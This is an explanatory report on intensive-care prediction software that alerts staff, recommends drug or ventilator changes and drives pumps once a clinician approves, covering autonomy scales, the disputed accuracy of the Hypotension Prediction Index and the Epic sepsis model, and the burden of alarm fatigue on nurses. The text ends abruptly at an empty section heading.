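# Intensive-care AI that alerts, recommends and acts through devices only after a clinician approves

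## Intensive care and the confirmation step

Software can now use critically ill patients' measurements to predict that they will deteriorate and to propose treatment. In one design, the software alerts staff, recommends a specific change, such as a faster drug infusion, and sends that change to a ventilator or infusion pump once a clinician approves it. The confirmation step is the point at which the clinician approves, changes or refuses the recommendation. The design is appealing because it could speed up treatment while still requiring a person's approval. Its safety depends on whether staff can attend to the alerts they receive and whether clinicians change or refuse harmful recommendations.

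### The unit and its machines

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for people whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing, or could fail within hours. Nurses stay at or near the bedside day and night, and each cares for very few patients, often only one or two. Doctors set the treatment plan within a hierarchy. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a qualitative analysis of critical care work, notes that attending physicians must sign off on what residents propose. Pharmacists and physiotherapists also work in the unit, and some countries have respiratory therapists, who manage the ventilators.

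A patient monitor shows heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, which is often measured through a thin tube in an artery. A ventilator pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a vein at a rate set in millilitres per hour, and a very sick patient may have many of them. All these devices sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit or the device has a fault. In this report, an alert is a warning from a prediction model that the patient may deteriorate or need treatment. It often comes while every measurement is still within its limits.

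Intensive-care treatment changes by the hour because the patient's condition does. In *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) collected mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, every minute for up to three days in 66 patients at the Royal Infirmary in Edinburgh. Every patient had a target, which was 65 mmHg in four cases out of five, but 83% had at least one spell of five minutes or more below it, and one in five spent over a tenth of the monitored time below it. Pressures also rose above target. Patients on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, averaged about 78 mmHg, though most had a target of 65. Their median vasopressor dose fell from 11 mg on the first day to 0.7 mg on the third, so somebody had to keep adjusting the pumps. The figures describe ICU patients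 in general at one hospital, and only three of the 66 were there chiefly because of sepsis.

### One patient and one change of dose

Ms Reid, an invented patient, is 58 and weighs 80 kg. She has pneumonia that has led to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Her blood vessels have widened and begun to leak, and her blood pressure has dropped. For patients like her, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which for her is 2.4 litres, and then a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in America) is the first choice. The guidelines recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg and accept a range of about 5 mmHg around it, since blood pressure can't be held at exactly one number. For patients aged 65 or over, they suggest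 a target of 60 to 65 mmHg.

By two in the morning Ms Reid has had her fluid and is receiving noradrenaline at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her syringe contains 80 micrograms per millilitre, so the pump runs at 3.0 ml an hour. The dose is modest. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* describes an ICU that adds a second drug when noradrenaline above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute does not maintain blood pressure.

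A patient's mean arterial pressure falls from 72 to 67 over twenty minutes. No alarm sounds, because the monitor's limit is 65. A prediction model combines the trend with her heart rate and recent doses, and estimates an 80% chance that her pressure will fall below 65 within 15 minutes. This prediction becomes an alert when a message appears on her nurse's screen. The system then recommends a specific treatment or device setting, in this case raising the noradrenaline to 0.07. The nurse checks the patient and the pressure trace, and approves the change. The pump then speeds up to 4.2 ml an hour and, if the recommendation was right, her pressure rises within minutes.

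The nurse may have information that the software lacks. A colleague may have just turned Ms Reid on her side, leaving the pressure sensor too high and the reading falsely low, or she may be bleeding and need blood more than noradrenaline. MacKay and colleagues discarded every dip shorter than five minutes to keep detached probes and flushed lines out of their figures, but a nurse has to judge whether a dip is real as it happens. The target is also a matter of judgement. Of the 18 consultants MacKay and colleagues interviewed, six used a standard target other than 65, and several objected to aiming for one number in a patient who showed other signs of good blood flow.

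A nurse is often the person who confirms. A doctor commonly prescribes the drug with a target pressure and a maximum dose, and the nurse adjusts the rate within that prescription. In Edinburgh the bedside nurse knew the patient's target in 62 of the 66 cases, while a poster at the bedside gave it in only 12. But the ICU with the 0.1 threshold leaves the dose to the treating physician's discretion. For a ventilator, the person who confirms may be a respiratory therapist. "A clinician approves" can therefore mean approval by a consultant on a ward round or by a nurse on a night shift who is also watching another patient.

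### Four arrangements

Hospitals can connect a prediction about Ms Reid to her pump in different ways, and the differences are clearest when nobody answers the message.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the new rate | Who changes the pump | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Nurse or doctor, with no proposal from the system | Nurse, by hand | The rate stays at 3.0 ml an hour; the monitor's alarm sounds once the pressure passes its limit |
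| Open-loop advice | Nurse or doctor, with a proposed rate on the screen | Nurse, by hand | The rate stays the same and the proposal goes out of date |
| Confirmed device action | Nurse or doctor, by approving, changing or refusing the proposed rate | The pump, once it receives the approved rate | The rate stays the same and the proposal goes out of date |
| Closed-loop control under supervision | The controller, within limits that a clinician has set | The pump | The rate rises anyway and goes on changing |

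Open-loop advice and confirmed device action differ by only one manual step. With open-loop advice, a nurse who agrees still has to go to the pump and enter the value, such as 4.2. This takes time and allows typing errors, such as 42 for 4.2, but it also gives her a second look at the pump, the line and the patient. Confirmed device action removes both the risk of a typing error and the second look.

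Doing nothing also has consequences for a patient in shock. Under the first three arrangements, Ms Reid's blood pressure keeps falling if nobody answers the message. Under closed-loop control, the controller keeps working without a response, which helps her if the reading is correct but overdoses her if the sensor has slipped. Some designs mix the two by announcing a change and making it after a delay unless somebody objects. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises, distinguishes these designs from those that require approval. At level 5 the system acts only after the user approves, so a change doesn't happen if the nurse is busy elsewhere. At level 6 the user has a set time to veto the change, so it goes ahead if the nurse doesn't respond.

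A hospital that buys a "human-in-the-loop" pump learns very little from that label about what happens when a nurse touches the screen, because the phrase is used for several different arrangements. In *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues (2020) use "clinician-in-the-loop" both for a physician, nurse or respiratory therapist who reads the monitor and sets the ventilator without software, and for computer programs that propose a setting. Huhle, Koch and colleagues, in *IntelliLung*, describe a human-in-the-loop system that recommends ventilator settings from hourly summaries of the patient's state. Clinicians accept or reject each recommendation on a screen, but the system is strictly advisory, so accepting a recommendation does not command the ventilator. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical imaging software,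 Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for a clinician who reviews the output before any clinical action and can override it.

Saying who does each task is more useful than giving a system a single autonomy label. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, divides autonomy in medical equipment into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. Under confirmed device action, the software generates Ms Reid's new rate, the nurse selects it, the pump executes it, and both the nurse and the software monitor the result. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends a similar breakdown for clinical robots because a single label can hide important differences in oversight.

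### Where two published scales put it

Most scales nevertheless give a system a single label. *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) presents a scale built around drug dosing, with sepsis as the main example. Level 0 is ordinary care. At Level 1, clinicians can see the AI's recommendation and make their own decision. At Level 2, the AI changes the doses while doctors check continually. At Level 3, the AI needs no continuous oversight and calls for help when it is uncertain. At Level 4, it has no human backup. Device action that needs a clinician's approval falls between Levels 1 and 2, because the clinician makes each decision, as at Level 1, but the system's output reaches the pump, as it can at Level 2.

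Festor and colleagues require little of a Level 1 system because a fault in it should barely affect the decisions of a team that could manage without it. This argument works for a clinician who forms her own view before glancing at the screen, but it is weaker for a nurse who approves a proposed rate with one touch and may be inclined to accept whatever the system suggests (automation bias). A hospital that classed clinician-approved device actions as Level 1 would probably test them too lightly.

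The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale with another purpose, the wording of the codes that American doctors use to report their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. A validated risk score, such as the prediction about Ms Reid, would count as augmentative. Software that derives its own conclusions and recommends a specific intervention counts as autonomous, and this class has three levels:

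- Level I: a physician or other qualified professional must implement or reject the recommendation.
- Level II: the professional has a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens.
- Level III: the software starts the action itself and continues unless a professional intervenes.

Confirmed device action belongs at Level I because nothing happens without approval. Open-loop advice belongs there too, because the scale does not distinguish between a nurse typing in the new rate and a pump receiving it directly once the nurse approves. A pump that waits for a nurse's approval is therefore near the bottom of one scale and "autonomous" on the other. The AMA's vocabulary is spreading, though regulators have their own categories. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that 43 codes use the vocabulary, up from one in 2021, in fields that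 include insulin dosing.

The scales also classify closed-loop systems differently. Festor and colleagues put systems that control blood pressure during surgery at Level 2, because an anaesthetist watches throughout, and they put a ventilator that weans patients off its own support at Level 3. Both would fit Level III of the AMA's autonomous class.

### From the iron lung to software advice

Von Platen and colleagues trace automated ventilation, in which the machine adjusts itself, to 1953. That year a researcher named Saxton presented an iron lung, a chamber that moves air in and out of the lungs by changing the pressure around the body. His adjusted the pressure to keep the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath at a target. Researchers began using digital computers for this task in 1973. The review lists 18 such carbon dioxide controllers from 1957 to 2004. None went beyond proof of concept,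 and one was tried on a single sheep and another on a single cat.

Computerised protocols encoded the rules that staff followed when adjusting a ventilator and proposed the next setting. They were open-loop, meaning that a clinician had to be present to make the change. Other groups let the software change the settings itself. GANESH, a 1992 program that adjusted a ventilator's support to the patient's breathing, became NéoGanesh in 1997 and later a commercial product, Dräger's SmartCare/PS. Hamilton Medical's INTELLiVENT-ASV goes further and adjusts both oxygen and the removal of carbon dioxide.

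Infusions have a shorter history. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis from past treatment decisions. Three years later its developers were still preparing it for evaluation in current patients. In *Fully automated life support* (2018), Klingert, Peter and colleagues connected a monitor, a ventilator and remote-controlled infusion pumps to one computer system. It kept three healthy, anaesthetised pigs stable for 72 hours each without anyone changing the device settings by hand. The system managed breathing, fluids, glucose, calcium and acid balance, but it did not control vasopressors, and healthy pigs are a poor model for Ms Reid. The experiment shows that software can control ICU pumps and ventilators, so the missing evidence about device action after a clinician's approval is mostly clinical.

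Open-loop advice is better documented than confirmed device action. It has been studied through the ventilation protocols and, more recently, in projects such as IntelliLung. Closed-loop ventilation has been tested in randomised trials, and products are on the market. Research registers provide little information about confirmed action, which falls between the two. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 8,532 registered AI studies from all of healthcare and coded 184 of them as closed-loop or adaptive. It grouped every alert, score and recommendation that left a clinician in charge of the resulting action into one broad level, so its counts do not distinguish a pump that waits for approval from a message on a screen. Most of the evidence on the confirmation step therefore comes from studies of how clinicians treat advice and how devices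 behave when software controls them.

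## Predicting that a patient will deteriorate

Every alert begins with a calculation on data that monitors, laboratories and nurses have already recorded. If most alerts are wrong, a nurse like Ms Reid's has good reason to distrust the next one, even if it is right.

### From measurements to a score

The data arrive at different speeds. A pressure line in an artery gives a continuous waveform, which software can summarise every few seconds. Monitors typically store heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure about once a minute. Laboratory results come every few hours and reflect the patient's condition when the blood was drawn. Drug records come from the pumps or from nurses, who may enter a dose some time after giving it. Blood lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and staff seldom test for it in a patient who looks well, so the absence of a test is also informative.

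The developer then has to define the event and how far ahead the model should predict it. Low blood pressure (hypotension) is usually defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute, and models usually predict it 5, 10 or 15 minutes ahead. The cut-off is debatable, but anyone with the pressure trace can apply it. Other models predict different events. Hornick (2026), in *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high*, reports on one that estimates a ventilated patient's risk of extubation failure after staff remove the breathing tube.

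Sepsis is much harder to define because no single measurement marks its start. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at three American hospitals in which reviewers agreed on the hour of onset in only 36% of cases. A prediction that one reviewer would place six hours before onset can therefore be late by another reviewer's reading of the chart.

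Many models use logistic regression to produce the score. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If Ms Reid's falling pressure, heart rate and recent doses add up to a z of 1.4, her risk is 1 / (1 + 0.247), or 80%. During training, the software adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded cases as closely as possible. Neural networks and models built from many small decision trees can capture more complicated patterns, but they also produce a score.

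A score triggers an alert when it crosses a threshold, and some systems wait briefly first to filter out momentary changes. *Acumen™ hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* (Bao, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, which displays a message once its score, on a scale of 0 to 100, has exceeded 85 for two consecutive updates, 20 seconds apart.

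### Counting right and wrong alerts

Three measures describe how well a threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of assessments made before an event that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of assessments not followed by an event that trigger no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the predicted event. Nurses directly experience only this last measure, because they see the alerts but not the assessments that trigger none.

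Suppose a 20-bed unit scores every patient hourly, making 480 assessments a day, and 2% of these assessments precede an event. The table compares two models, each with a sensitivity of 80%.

| | 90% specificity | 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments before an event | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Correct alerts | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| False alerts | 47.0 | 9.4 |
| All alerts in a day | about 55 | about 17 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 45% |

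Most alerts are false in both columns because uneventful hours outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate in uneventful hours produces many false alerts. The hospital would need a better model to get from the first column to the second, because raising the threshold on the current one would also make it miss more events.

Papers usually summarise accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Researchers try every threshold and plot the sensitivity against the share of uneventful assessments that trigger a false alert. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen assessment before an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

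If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the model with 90% specificity has an AUC of about 0.93 and the model with 98% has about 0.98. Both AUCs look excellent and close together, yet the first model produces three times as many alerts as the second. The AUC also stays the same when events become rarer, but the positive predictive value falls. If only 0.5% of assessments preceded an event, the first model's positive predictive value would drop from 14% to about 4%. For this reason, Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, argue that the AUC is useful for comparing models but lacks clinical relevance.

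### How the Hypotension Prediction Index works

The most closely studied prediction model of this kind is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which the American company Edwards Lifesciences sells as part of its monitors. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave along the arteries, and a sensor connected to the arterial line (or a cuff around the finger) records the wave's shape, including how steeply it rises and how it falls. According to *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022), the developers examined 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23 for a logistic regression. The exact formula is secret. The monitor shows a new index value between 0 and 100 every 20 seconds.

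In the 2018 external validation that introduced the index, the AUC was 0.95 five minutes before an event. Enevoldsen and Vistisen thought the curve looked too good, because at one threshold the index predicted more than 60% of events with almost no false alerts. They found it hard to imagine how anyone could predict blood pressure with such certainty.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen attributed this to how the developers picked their examples. The developers represented "hypotension ahead" with the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at the time, and "no hypotension ahead" with the reading at the midpoint of a half-hour in which the pressure stayed above 75. A reading of 70 could therefore enter the data only if hypotension followed it. In those data, a rule that called every pressure below 75 dangerous would never give a false alert, though many real patients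 stay at 70 for hours without getting worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that the index did little more than apply this rule.

A value of 85 also does not mean an 85% risk, because the developers chose events and non-events separately. The proportion of events in their data therefore did not match the proportion in a ward or theatre.

### The reply and the comparison with plain blood pressure

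Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, answered with a reanalysis of 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies, 83% in surgery and 17% in intensive care. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards. The team went through the readings in order and checked whether hypotension followed each one, instead of starting from selected events. The AUC at five minutes dropped from 0.957 to 0.923, which they still considered excellent. They also reported that none of the 23 features is mean arterial pressure itself, and that at a pressure of 75 the index can range from 7 to 98.

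This reply answers the charge that the reported accuracy came mostly from the selection. It gives much less support to the claim that the index adds something to the pressure already shown on the monitor, because current pressure alone had an AUC of 0.932 in the same analysis. Davies and colleagues objected that any slowly changing measurement predicts itself well, and they showed that heart rate does so too, with an AUC of 0.97 for falling below 60 beats a minute ten minutes later. Their point is sound, but if a current reading so easily gives a high AUC, the index's 0.923 is weak evidence that the waveform contributes anything.

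Their more practical objection to relying on pressure was that treating everyone at 72 mmHg would mean a lot of unnecessary vasopressor. Only 18% of readings of exactly 72 in their patients with arterial lines led to hypotension within 15 minutes. But an alarm set at 72 also sounds at lower pressures, such as 70 and 66, where the risk is higher. A fair test has to include every reading at or below 72 and count the index's alerts in the same way. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in 100 surgical patients in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*. The positive predictive value was 32% for the index and 33% for a pressure threshold of 72. A threshold of 73 agreed with the index's alert 97% of the time.

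Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, found a possible advantage for the index and traced it to a simple cause. They studied 91 patients during surgery, with the index hidden from the anaesthetists. Lead time in the table is the average time between a correct signal and the start of hypotension.

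| Signal | Lead time (minutes) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.4 | 31% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds (the pop-up) | 2.6 | 56% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 | 27% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 | 20% |

The pop-up was right much more often than any pressure alarm. When Rellum and colleagues made the pressure alarms wait 40 seconds too, the differences largely disappeared. The wait seems to explain most of the pop-up's advantage, and a hospital could add it to an ordinary monitor alarm at little cost. Rellum and colleagues point out that trials still need to test whether a delayed alarm would serve patients equally well.

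The critics' case has grown stronger. *Con: The Hypotension Prediction Index Is Not a Validated Predictor*, a position paper on their side, reports that an erratum has retracted the main conclusion of one published validation study. It calls for the developers to revalidate or rebuild the index, and to show that it beats a free pressure alarm set between 70 and 75. Ms Reid's pressure fell from 72 to 67 over twenty minutes, so an alarm set just below 72 would have sounded near the start of the fall.

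### The index in intensive care

Most of this evidence comes from operating theatres, where anaesthetic drugs, bleeding and surgical manipulation all change blood pressure. Early results from intensive care looked good. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients*, a study of 41 people with COVID-19, found an AUC of 0.95. At a threshold of 90, 69% of alerts were correct, with a median lead time of about four minutes. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* covered 282 patients who were breathing for themselves, most of them in intensive care, and found an AUC of 0.94. Neither AUC shows whether the index predicts hypotension better than the patient's current blood pressure does.

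In a Swiss study, *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026) followed 40 intensive-care patients while a machine filtered their blood and removed fluid, which often lowers blood pressure. The monitor did not show the index, and the researchers calculated it afterwards for 1,243 hours of recordings. The index had an AUC of 0.89, a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 82%. However, only 55% of the alerts staff would have received came before an episode of instability, and the average lead time was 103 seconds.

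Those alerts also came late. At the time of a correct alert, the mean pressure averaged 63 mmHg, already below the limit that the index is supposed to predict it will cross. The index was 85 or higher for a third of the monitored time, so for long stretches a nurse would have learned little new from the alert.

Monard and colleagues then counted only new episodes and new alerts, meaning alerts that came after an hour without one. Of 147 new alerts, 33 (22%) were correct, rising to 31% when the required gap was three minutes. With the one-hour gap, about four in five new episodes had no new alert in the 15 minutes before them, but this somewhat overstates the misses because an alert that had been on for a while did not count as new. The study had few patients, and their low blood pressure had an unusual cause, but it shows how much positive predictive value depends on how alerts and episodes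 are counted. If a continuing episode sets off an alert every 20 seconds, one event can count as hundreds of correct predictions.

The definition of the event matters at least as much. In a separate analysis of surgical patients, Davies and colleagues found that 95% of alerts were correct. They counted an alert as correct if it came before either hypotension or an abnormal value of one of several other circulation measurements, such as low output from the heart. The 95% and 22% figures therefore cover different events as well as different patients.

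A lead time of two or three minutes is tight for a system that waits for approval. In that time a nurse has to notice the alert, look at the patient and decide, and the drug has to take effect. Having the device act once the nurse approves saves a little time, but it cannot make up for an alert that arrives when blood pressure is already low.

### Trials of the index during surgery

An index that mostly tracks blood pressure could still help if it prompted anaesthetists to act sooner. In the trial by Bao and colleagues, 406 surgical patients spent an average of 9 minutes below 65 mmHg, against 25 minutes for earlier patients at the same hospitals. The trial had no randomised control group, and the reduction fell from 65% to 35% when the researchers compared a similar group with patients treated over the same period.

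Most randomised trials have found less hypotension. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a pilot trial by Maheshwari and colleagues in 214 patients that found no reduction, possibly because anaesthetists did not follow the alerts or had too little warning. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a newer trial in 96 women having planned caesarean sections. Blood pressure in the index group did not fall nearly as far below 65 mmHg as in the control group, and fewer women felt sick or vomited.

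Benefits to organs have been harder to find. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 27 of them in Spain. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients in the index group and 7.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Complications of any kind affected 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the others. The trial did not record blood pressure during the operation or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so its results don't show whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or whether preventing it made no difference to the kidneys.

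A smaller trial points towards the second explanation. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anaesthesia, summarises a study by Habicher and colleagues of 150 people having lung surgery. Management guided by the index reduced hypotension, but five patients in that group had kidney injury, compared with three in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. A meta-analysis of trials in abdominal surgery, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (2025), also found signs of less hypotension. It called the clinical relevance uncertain because staff knew which patients had the index and the risk of bias was high.

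These trials mostly compared the index with usual care, which leaves open whether a cheaper alarm would have worked as well. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) is the protocol for a Dutch trial that tests the index against a plain pressure alarm in surgical patients and lets clinicians decide whether to treat.

### Sepsis models

Sepsis prediction has a longer window, usually hours, which would give staff far more time to act, but sepsis is less clearly defined. The best-known example is a model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, built into its software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

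Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays and caught a third of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. An alert could have changed care for only 7% of the patients with sepsis, those whom the model flagged and clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics. The study covered a whole hospital, where sepsis is rarer than in an intensive care unit.

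Epic then revised the model. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT, 2022) reported that the company had changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis onset, and now advised hospitals to tune the model to their own patients before using it.

Other sepsis models have reported better figures, also mainly from outside intensive care. Nguyen and colleagues describe several:

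- Cooper and colleagues used six clinical variables in a logistic regression at a 255-bed community hospital and reached an AUC of about 0.85.
- Goh and colleagues in Singapore added the text of doctors' notes to the structured record. Their AUC was as high as 0.94 twelve hours before onset, and they reported up to 17% fewer false positives.
- A review of 21 studies in heart patients in intensive care, which covered more than sepsis, found AUCs from 0.79 to 0.96. About three-quarters of the studies had never tested their model at another hospital.

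That last finding is a reason to read the other numbers with caution, because Epic's model also seemed to perform well until it was tested elsewhere. Accuracy can fall in the original hospital too, as patients and recording habits change. And an AUC of 0.94, whether for sepsis or hypotension, doesn't show how many alerts a day the model would produce or how many would be right.

### When treatment changes the answer

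Every figure so far depends on labels, the record of whether the event happened after each prediction. But hospital staff try to prevent the event. Suppose Ms Reid's alert is correct and her nurse raises the noradrenaline in time. Her pressure never drops below 65, and the record shows an alert with no event after it. A researcher who counts such cases mechanically will count an alert that helped prevent the event as a false alert.

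Hiding the score from staff removes some of the distortion. Michard and colleagues argue that only studies that hide it give a fair positive predictive value, and they cite one by Massari and colleagues that found 62%, about double the roughly 30% in two other recent studies. They conclude that between a third and two-thirds of the index's alerts are false. Some distortion remains even when the score is hidden, because a nurse who can see the pressure falling on the ordinary monitor will treat it anyway.

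Researchers have tried to correct for this in the analysis. Davies and colleagues had no record of treatments, so they assumed one wherever a low pressure jumped by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in two minutes, and excluded those periods. Their results barely changed under other assumptions. Monard and colleagues instead counted starting noradrenaline, or substantially raising the dose, as an event in itself. Under this definition, the correct alert for Ms Reid is counted as correct, but what counts as an event now depends partly on the clinician's decision. A model trained on such labels partly learns to predict what staff do, whether or not they were right.

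The distortion affects training as well as testing. If nurses nearly always treat a certain pattern promptly, patients with that pattern will rarely deteriorate in the records, and the model may learn that the pattern is safe. It would then give a low risk score to patients who are safe only because nurses treat them promptly.

Orders that staff have already placed cause the opposite error, making a model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, lactate and antibiotics, often hours before the patient meets the formal definition. A model that uses these orders, or their results, can raise the patient's risk score because the doctor is worried. The prediction counts as early because it comes before the official onset, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

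*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study also excluded predictions made after signs that clinicians had recognised the illness, such as a blood culture or antibiotics. The model's limited skill seems to have come from patients whom staff were already treating.

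A system that acts through a pump makes the first of these problems worse. When a nurse approves a correct recommendation and the pump carries it out, the treatment prevents the deterioration that would have confirmed the prediction. The hospital therefore cannot tell from its logs alone which alerts were false.

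## How many alerts staff can act on

A model's alerts add to the many alarms already in an intensive-care room. Ms Reid's monitor, ventilator and pumps all have their own, which continue to sound when software monitors her too. Whether her nurse acts on an alert depends partly on how many signals the nurse has already dealt with that shift, and how many of them mattered.

### Counting the alarms

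Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days at a 27-bed Australian unit for heart and lung patients. That is about 41 an hour for each occupied bed. Ventilators added about 12 an hour, estimated from the logs of seven machines. Together they produced an alarm at each bed every 69 seconds on average. The true rate was higher, because the team had no data from infusion pumps.

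Alarm counts from different hospitals are hard to compare because some include silent messages and others don't. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm over a month in five ICUs with 77 beds in total. It reports 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about 1,250 when alarms that only appeared on the screen are included.

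Staff in the Australian unit acted on 5% of the monitor alarms. The share that needed action could be higher, since a busy nurse can miss an alarm that mattered. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* (2025) puts the actionable share in ICUs below 23%.

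Many of the other alarms are accurate. For example, a patient's oxygen level does drop when a nurse clears the breathing tube, but it usually recovers without treatment. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 71% of ICU alarms were valid and 15% were false, so better sensors would leave most of the alarm burden in place.

### From many alarms to slow responses

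Alert fatigue probably develops through ordinary learning. A nurse finds that most alarms stop by themselves, so she finishes what she is doing before she looks. Usually nothing bad happens, so she concludes that waiting was reasonable. Over time she may also silence alarms without checking the patient. When an alarm does matter, it sounds like the others, and she responds just as slowly.

In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses on a children's ward to measure how slowly they responded to alarms. Patients there are less ill than in intensive care. According to Becker's Hospital Review, an American trade magazine, the study covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment.

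HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, and at that rate would more than quadruple over twelve hours.

A slow response can reflect good judgement as well as fatigue. Bonafide told HealthDay, a medical news service, that the nurses were doing "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important", and the delays endangered none of the 100 children. The video alone doesn't show whether a nurse has stopped noticing alarms or has correctly guessed that one can wait.

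An earlier study by the same group, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), comes closer to isolating the effect of alarm exposure. In both a children's ICU and a ward, nurses responded more slowly the more non-actionable alarms they had faced in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a hectic two hours could have caused both the alarms and the delays.

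The evidence is weaker on whether alert fatigue harms patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, from January 2009 to June 2012, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. The count has no denominator and doesn't show how many of the deaths involved fatigue rather than, say, a disconnected sensor.

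*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 13 articles that relies heavily on nurses' self-reports. In one article, 93% of nurses reported that fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. The review also describes a patient who died after staff switched off the alarms following surgery and didn't switch them back on.

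Questionnaires don't always show the expected link between alarm exposure and fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not have significantly higher fatigue scores than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

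### What prediction adds

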